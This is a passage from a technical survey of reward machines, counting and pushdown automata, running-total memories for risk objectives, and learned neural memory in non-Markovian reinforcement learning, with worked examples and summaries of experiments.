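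*DeepDFA* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2026) addresses an easier problem, in which the agent knows the automaton but can't recognise the events. In one task, the agent must visit a pickaxe and a gem in either order, then a door, while avoiding lava. The automaton's matrices stay fixed, and the rewards train only the image network. Across the paper's experiments, which also included classifying image sequences, this method did better than recurrent networks and transformers, which couldn't use the known rule.

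Rewards may still not identify every event. In the pickaxe task, the network could swap "pickaxe" and "gem" without changing any prediction, because the rule treats them alike. This matters only if someone reuses the network for a task that depends on their order.

### Signs of a wrong automaton

The clearest sign that the memory is wrong is a reward conflict, which is Hyde and Santos's term for two steps with the same old state, action and new state but different rewards. If the steps also start in the same memory state, and rewards are deterministic, the memory must be wrong. With noisy rewards, one should compare their distributions instead. For example, if deliveries from one memory state earn an average reward of 1 after gold and 1.1 after platinum over hundreds of episodes, the machine has probably merged two states that should be separate.

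A machine that keeps growing is also suspicious, and the pattern of growth can point to the cause:

| The number of states grows with | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| more episodes of the same length | noise in the rewards or labels |
| longer episodes | an objective that is not value-regular, or a learner that cannot represent cycles |
| more maps or layouts | a machine that memorises places instead of events |

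For example, the rule "the counts are equal now" needs 13 states for 12-step episodes and more for longer ones, however many episodes the learner sees. But growth with episode length doesn't prove that an objective lacks a finite automaton. To save time, Hyde and Santos assumed in their experiments that a machine never returns to a state it has left. Under that assumption, even "the gap is divisible by 3" needs more states as episodes get longer.

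Gaon and Brafman limited the DFA to 20 states. If EDSM returned a larger one, their program counted this as a failure, halved the maximum length of the unrewarded histories and tried again. This keeps the DFA manageable, but it can make the program miss a rule that needs a long memory.

High reward is weak evidence that the automaton is right. In the task that combined coffee and mail, some of Hyde and Santos's agents learned only one of the two possible orders and still performed optimally. In one of Gaon and Brafman's experiments, Q-learning did slightly better with automata learned by EDSM than with the correct one, because the learned automata had partly encoded the objects' positions on that map. Testing the automaton's reward predictions on a new map, with histories that the trained policy would not produce, can expose such mistakes.

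## Objectives that no finite automaton can express

Some objectives, such as "the counts are equal now" and the discounted return, fail the continuation-equivalence test even on feasible histories. A designer with such an objective can approximate it, use a machine whose memory can grow, store a number instead of an automaton state, or train a neural network to learn what to remember.

### Cutting off and rounding

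Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. After $n$ steps, all later rewards together add at most

$$0.99^n\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = 100 \times 0.99^n,$$

which first drops below 0.1 at $n = 688$. Now take the function that equals the discounted return for the first 688 steps and then keeps its value forever. It is never more than 0.1 away from the true return. It is also value-regular, because it takes finitely many values and the first 688 letters of a history settle which one. The same argument works for any accuracy, and halving the error takes only 69 more steps.

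If the doughnut server earns 1 for each doughnut that goes to A, an exact memory for the cut-off function needs at least $10^{207}$ states. There are $2^{688}$, or about $10^{207}$, ways to hand out 688 doughnuts, and each gives a different return. If two returns were equal, subtracting one from the other would give a polynomial with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 that has 99/100 as a root, but the leading coefficient of such a polynomial would have to be divisible by 100.

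Rounding greatly reduces the number of states. The server can store the step number and the total so far, rounded to the nearest 0.0002 after each step. The rounding errors then add up to less than 0.07, and the memory has 689 × 500,001, or about 345 million, states. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 needs only 6.9 million states, but the error can reach about 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent that only maximises the expected return needs no memory, but tracking the total is useful when something else depends on the return, such as a penalty for risk.

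Rounding doesn't help with the rule about equal counts, because its value can switch between 0 and 1 however long the history is, so any finite memory is completely wrong after some histories. But if the server collects that value as a discounted reward, mistakes after step 688 change the total by at most 0.1. A counter that stops at −344 and +344 makes no mistakes through step 688, for the same reason that a counter stopping at 6 was enough for 12-step episodes, so its 689 states are enough to keep the total error within 0.1.

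Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a similar cut-off for training, at a step where discounting has made rewards negligible. Their experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$ and stop episodes after 200 steps, when a reward still has 13% of its undiscounted value.

### Counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to a reward machine. Each counter holds a non-negative integer. The machine's next move depends on its state, the label, and whether each counter is zero. The move changes the state, adds a fixed amount to each counter or subtracts 1 from it, and outputs a reward.

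One counter is enough for the rule about equal counts:

```
level:     a → A ahead;  b → B ahead
A ahead:   a → add 1;    b → subtract 1, or → level if the counter is 0
B ahead:   b → add 1;    a → subtract 1, or → level if the counter is 0
```

Every move to "level" earns a reward of 1. The counter stores the gap minus one, because the machine tests for zero before it updates the counter. If it stored the gap itself, the zero test couldn't distinguish a gap of 1, which the next doughnut may close, from a gap of 2.

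In the main experiment of Bester and colleagues, an agent on a grid must keep visiting the letter A until it turns into B, then visit B and C, and then visit D exactly as many times as it visited A. The number of visits to A, $N$, is random. A single counting automaton handles every $N$. The competing agents used a separate reward machine for each $N$ and had to learn a policy for each. Over 40 trials, they needed more experience than the agent with the counting automaton. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reward machines, because episodes had a maximum length and one larger reward machine could have covered every $N$ possible within it.

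A second task gives a fairer comparison of size. The agent collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each recipient, and delivers everything. The counting automaton needs two counters and three non-terminal states, whatever the amount of mail, while the reward machine needs a separate state for each combination of stage and counter values. Bester and colleagues had to write complex algorithms to generate the reward machines. On a third task, which a finite automaton can express, agents learned about equally fast with either kind of machine.

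The proof that Q-learning with replay converges to an optimal policy relies on a limit on episode length. If episodes last at most $H$ steps, no counter can exceed $H$ times the largest increment, so the product MDP is finite. Without a limit, the Q-table is infinite and the proof no longer applies.

Counters also make a machine harder to check. A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide in general whether it will ever give a reward. A search for dead ends, or for a history on which two versions of the machine differ, may therefore run forever.

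### A stack

A pushdown reward machine has finitely many states and one stack, a list that it can change only at the top. At each step it reads the label and the top symbol, replaces that symbol with a string (possibly an empty one), and outputs a reward. In the maze task, where the agent must return from a treasure by the same path, the machine pushes every move on the way out onto the stack. On the way back, it checks that each move is the opposite of the top symbol and removes that symbol. A finite automaton can't do this for paths of every length because it would need a different state for each outbound path.

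After ten moves, the stack can hold any one of over a million paths, but the policy needs only the top symbol, which has five possible values (four directions, or none). *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* tests this by training two agents with Q-learning on mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. The machine kept the whole stack in both cases. The agent that saw only the top symbol learned all three mazes, while the agent that saw the whole stack learned only the smallest.

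Hiding the stack can hurt an agent's performance. In another task, the stack holds between one and five symbols for paint stains, and the agent must request the right amount of soap. Agents that could see more of the symbols did better, and only the one that saw the whole stack behaved optimally.

The paper proposes a check for whether the top $k$ symbols are enough. The designer solves the full problem, with the stack limited to the episode length, and verifies that any two states that look the same to the restricted agent have the same value and the same best actions. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because it is enough for one action to be optimal in all the states that look alike. In the maze, for example, a taller stack means a longer way back and so a lower discounted value, but the best next move is the same.

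With bounded rewards and $\gamma < 1$, the Bellman equation for the full stack has a unique bounded solution, and value iteration (applying the equation repeatedly) converges to it, even though there are infinitely many states. No program can store the complete table, but the 688-step cut-off also makes this problem finite. An agent that sees only the top symbol has no such guarantee. When the machine removes that symbol, the next one depends on stack contents the agent couldn't see, so the agent's view isn't Markov.

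One stack can do everything one counter can. Two counters can do everything one stack can, but on the maze task the number of counter values must grow exponentially with the length of the path. On the letter task, which one counter can handle, the choice of machine mattered less than what the policy learned from. The top-symbol agent and a counting agent with replay did best, while two agents without replay, one with the full stack and one with the full counter, did much worse. Stacks are also easier to check than pairs of counters, since Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that an algorithm can decide whether two deterministic pushdown automata accept the same language.

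### Rules that store values

The Runtime Monitoring Language takes a different approach, in which the memory is the part of the rule that the agent has yet to satisfy. Donnelly and colleagues write "some number of A's, then equally many B's" as:

```
Main = A<1>
A<n> = a, then (A<n+1> or B<n-1>)
B<n> = if n > 0: b, then B<n-1>; otherwise: b
```

After two A's, the remaining rule is "A<3> or B<1>". The second alternative requires exactly two B's. The monitor outputs whether the history satisfies the rule and whether that result can still change. The agent observes the remaining rule along with the environment state, and the designer can add a bonus each time the rule changes. This bonus isn't potential-based shaping, and each further A changes the remaining rule here, so an agent could collect bonuses indefinitely by visiting A.

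Rules can also store values from events. In one experiment, the letter A displays a number $N$ from 1 to 10, and the agent must then visit B, then C, then D $N$ times. Agents with the monitor learned the task for every $N$ tested. Agents with counting automata failed when $N$ was above 3, but only because Donnelly and colleagues had given the automata no transitions for larger numbers. For $N$ up to 3, the monitor agents learned faster than a counting agent with ordinary Q-learning but more slowly than one with replay. In a separate test with $N = 1$, agents that could see the monitor's state succeeded, while one that could not failed to learn reliably in 1,000 episodes.

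With the number limited to 10, a finite automaton could also have done this task. It could also do the task that the paper uses to compare specification lengths, where the agent must visit C or D depending on whether it has seen A at least $M$ times, for a fixed $M$. The monitoring rule stays the same length as $M$ grows, while reward machines and counting automata need about $M$ branches. Counting automata need them because they can test only whether a counter is zero, so they can't compare it with $M$ directly. This comparison shows that the notation is shorter, not that it recognises more. The equal-numbers rule above does go beyond finite automata. For such rules the set of remaining rules can be infinite, and Donnelly and colleagues note that tabular learning is then not guaranteed to converge. Nobody has yet worked out exactly which objectives the language can express.

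### Finite machines with richer conditions

Symbolic reward machines, which use conditions on the raw state (such as $2 \le x < 3$), can express no more than ordinary reward machines. Each machine has finitely many conditions, so if we label each step with the conditions that hold, an ordinary reward machine with the same states can replace it. Symbolic machines are easier to write, and also to learn, since a solver can find the bounds of each interval from observed rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* proves that tabular Q-learning with such a machine converges, and notes that the neural network version has no such guarantee. It also describes an earlier proposal of the same name whose conditions can depend on the entire trajectory. That version can express more, but the machine is hardly necessary when the conditions already have access to the history.

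*Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) makes the reward depend on a numeric quantity, such as distance. For example, while the agent is looking for gold, the machine gives a reward of $-d$ at each step, where $d$ is the distance to the gold, and it changes state only when $d = 0$. This also needs no extra memory, since ordinary reward machines can give rewards that depend on the environment state.

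In a simpler version, the agent earns $r$ for each step that brings it closer to a target and $R$ for reaching one. If there are two targets in opposite corners, every step brings it closer to one of them, so it could walk back and forth and earn $r$ forever. That would be worth $r/(1-\gamma)$. Levina and colleagues accordingly derive the condition

$$r < R\,(1-\gamma),$$

under which the shortest path is best. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $r$ must be below 0.1. They report that both kinds of machine learned significantly faster than the original kind in a crafting grid, which is evidence that frequent rewards help, not that more memory does.

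### Running totals

When the objective is a function of the total reward, the running total can serve as the memory. Two histories that end in the same state with the same total have the same prospects, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there. With discounting, it generally also needs to track the current discount. Welfare objectives, which score the final totals of several people, work the same way, with one running total per person.

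Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a common objective of this kind. At level 10%, it is the average return over the worst 10% of outcomes. For a return $G$ and a level $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b \left( b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(b - G,\, 0)\bigr] \right).$$

For a fixed target $b$, the agent has to minimise its expected shortfall below $b$. It needs to know only how much return it still lacks, which it updates after each reward $r$ by

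$$b' = \frac{b - r}{\gamma}.$$

If an agent is short by 10 and receives a reward of 1.9, with $\gamma = 0.9$, its new shortfall is $(10 - 1.9)/0.9 = 9$, measured in next-step units. This is the same calculation as for thresholds on discounted sums, with the sign reversed. The agent doesn't need to track the step number because discounting scales every possible shortfall by the same factor.

According to *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), Bäuerle and Ott introduced this idea in 2011, and later work extended it to other utilities and risk measures. The agent also has to choose the initial target. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the undiscounted version for episodes of fixed length. With the right initial target, a deterministic policy that depends on the step, the state and the amount still needed to reach the target can then achieve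 the best CVaR.

The drawbacks are a memory with infinitely many values and a reward signal that arrives late, since the shortfall is known only at the end of the episode. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that practitioners often cap rewards or use special training schedules, and proposes spreading the signal over the episode instead.

The running total isn't always necessary. In *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), the agent decides only when to stop and receives a single reward at that moment. No reward accumulates before then, so a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal.

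### The best of several attempts

Developers often let a language model try a hard problem several times and count only its best answer. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that makes $K$ attempts at the same task and is scored by its highest return. The reward within each attempt is Markov, but taking the maximum makes the objective depend on the returns of earlier attempts.

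In a version of the example, the agent has two attempts. A safe action scores 0.5 with probability 0.9, and a risky one scores 1 with probability 0.25. An agent that can't remember results does best by playing safe once and taking the risk once, which gives an average of 0.5875. An agent that remembers plays safe first. If that succeeds, it takes the risk, since failure now can't lower its score. Otherwise it plays safe again. This raises the average to 0.6075. The gain is larger for some tasks with many attempts, where the best policy that remembers results scores about 1.24 times as much as the best one that knows only which attempt it is on.

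Poiani and colleagues prove that, besides the state, the step and the number of the attempt, an agent needs to remember only the best return from earlier attempts and the total so far in the current one. They also show that it may need both. The first determines how much the agent has to lose, and the second how close the current attempt is to beating that best return.

These totals can still take exponentially many values. If the agent can choose between a reward of 0 and $2^{-h}$ at each step $h$, every sequence of choices leads to a different total. The solution is again to round the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and attempts of $H$ steps, rounding each reward to a grid of width $\kappa$ loses at most $2\kappa H$ in value. For 100 steps and a grid width of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 100. There are then about 9,900 possible totals, and so up to 98 million pairs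 of numbers. Exact planning is at least as hard as the subset-sum problem (deciding whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a target), even with two attempts. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it efficiently in general.

Learning also becomes harder. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best score with probability $1 - \delta$, a learner that can sample any state and action may need on the order of

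$$\frac{K\,|S||A|\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples, $K$ times as many as for a single attempt. With many attempts, a small difference in a small chance of success matters much more, and estimating it takes more data.

### Memory that a network learns

A designer who can't specify what an agent should remember can use a network that learns the rule for updating memory from training. Kar and colleagues give the agent a finite set of memory states and train two networks. One samples the next memory state with probabilities that depend on the old memory state, the last action and the new observation. The other picks an action based only on the memory state. Training treats the choice of memory state like an action, so memory updates that precede high rewards become more likely.

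The gradient provably shrinks towards zero, so learning settles down, though not necessarily at a good policy. Suppose the coffee robot's memory ignores requests and its actions ignore the memory. Changing only the memory doesn't help because the robot doesn't use it, and since the memory contains no information, the robot would gain nothing by starting to use it. If the robot already has the best policy without memory, the gradient is zero and training can stall there.

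In the experiments, this method did better on all five tasks than two methods that train the memory to predict future observations. The tasks included a maze whose cells look alike, treatment planning, and balancing a pole from velocities only. Each method had a million steps and ten runs per task. One of the two evaluations compared each run's best performance, which may overstate this method's advantage because its learning curves fluctuated more on some tasks. But its average curves were also higher.

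Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, looked at when rewards teach a network to remember. In their hardest task, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path, and a wrong step sends it back to the start. The path stays the same within an episode, so the agent has to remember which steps were safe. These are average success rates over ten runs:

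| Network | Reward at the goal only | With a bonus for novelty | Reward for progress on the path | Penalty for wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 18% | 31% | 0% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% | 26% | 0% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% | 75% | 0% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% | 67% | 0% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% | 44% | 0% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

A reward machine with one non-terminal state reproduces the reward in the first column, because the agent earns 1 at the goal. That reward doesn't train the network to remember the path. Rewarding progress does, but not just because the rewards are more frequent. When Malegaonkar and colleagues gave equally frequent rewards for re-entering known cells, every network with memory fell to 7% or less. The penalty doesn't change the best policy, but it trained the agents to stay on cells they knew to be safe. Adding the novelty bonus reversed the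 harm.

The ranking of the networks depends on the task. GRU and LSTM succeeded about 90% of the time at repeating ten symbols in reverse order, while RetNet and Mamba-2 almost never did. A stack can reverse the symbols without any training. On a third task, the agent only had to remember one object, but had to go and look at it first. GRU, LSTM and RetNet performed at chance without the novelty bonus and reached 91% to 98% with it.

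Neither study included an agent with an explicit automaton. *Pushdown Reward Machines* more directly compares an agent that has a pushdown reward machine with a recurrent network. The agent touches eight numbered balls, and the machine pushes "odd" or "even" onto its stack for each. The agent must then touch two other balls in the order the symbols come off the stack. On the smaller of two maps, the agent with the machine succeeded almost immediately, while the recurrent network improved but stayed unreliable. On the larger map, only the agent with the machine learned the task. However, that agent was given the rule, which the network had to discover.

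Explicit memory did worse when the policy had to learn a separate response for too many memory states, as with the full stack in the larger mazes. In the doughnut shop, a recurrent network also beat some of the hand-designed memories, but not the one with replay. On the invisible path, a correct reward machine wouldn't have helped, because the agent must remember something about the environment that the reward doesn't depend on.
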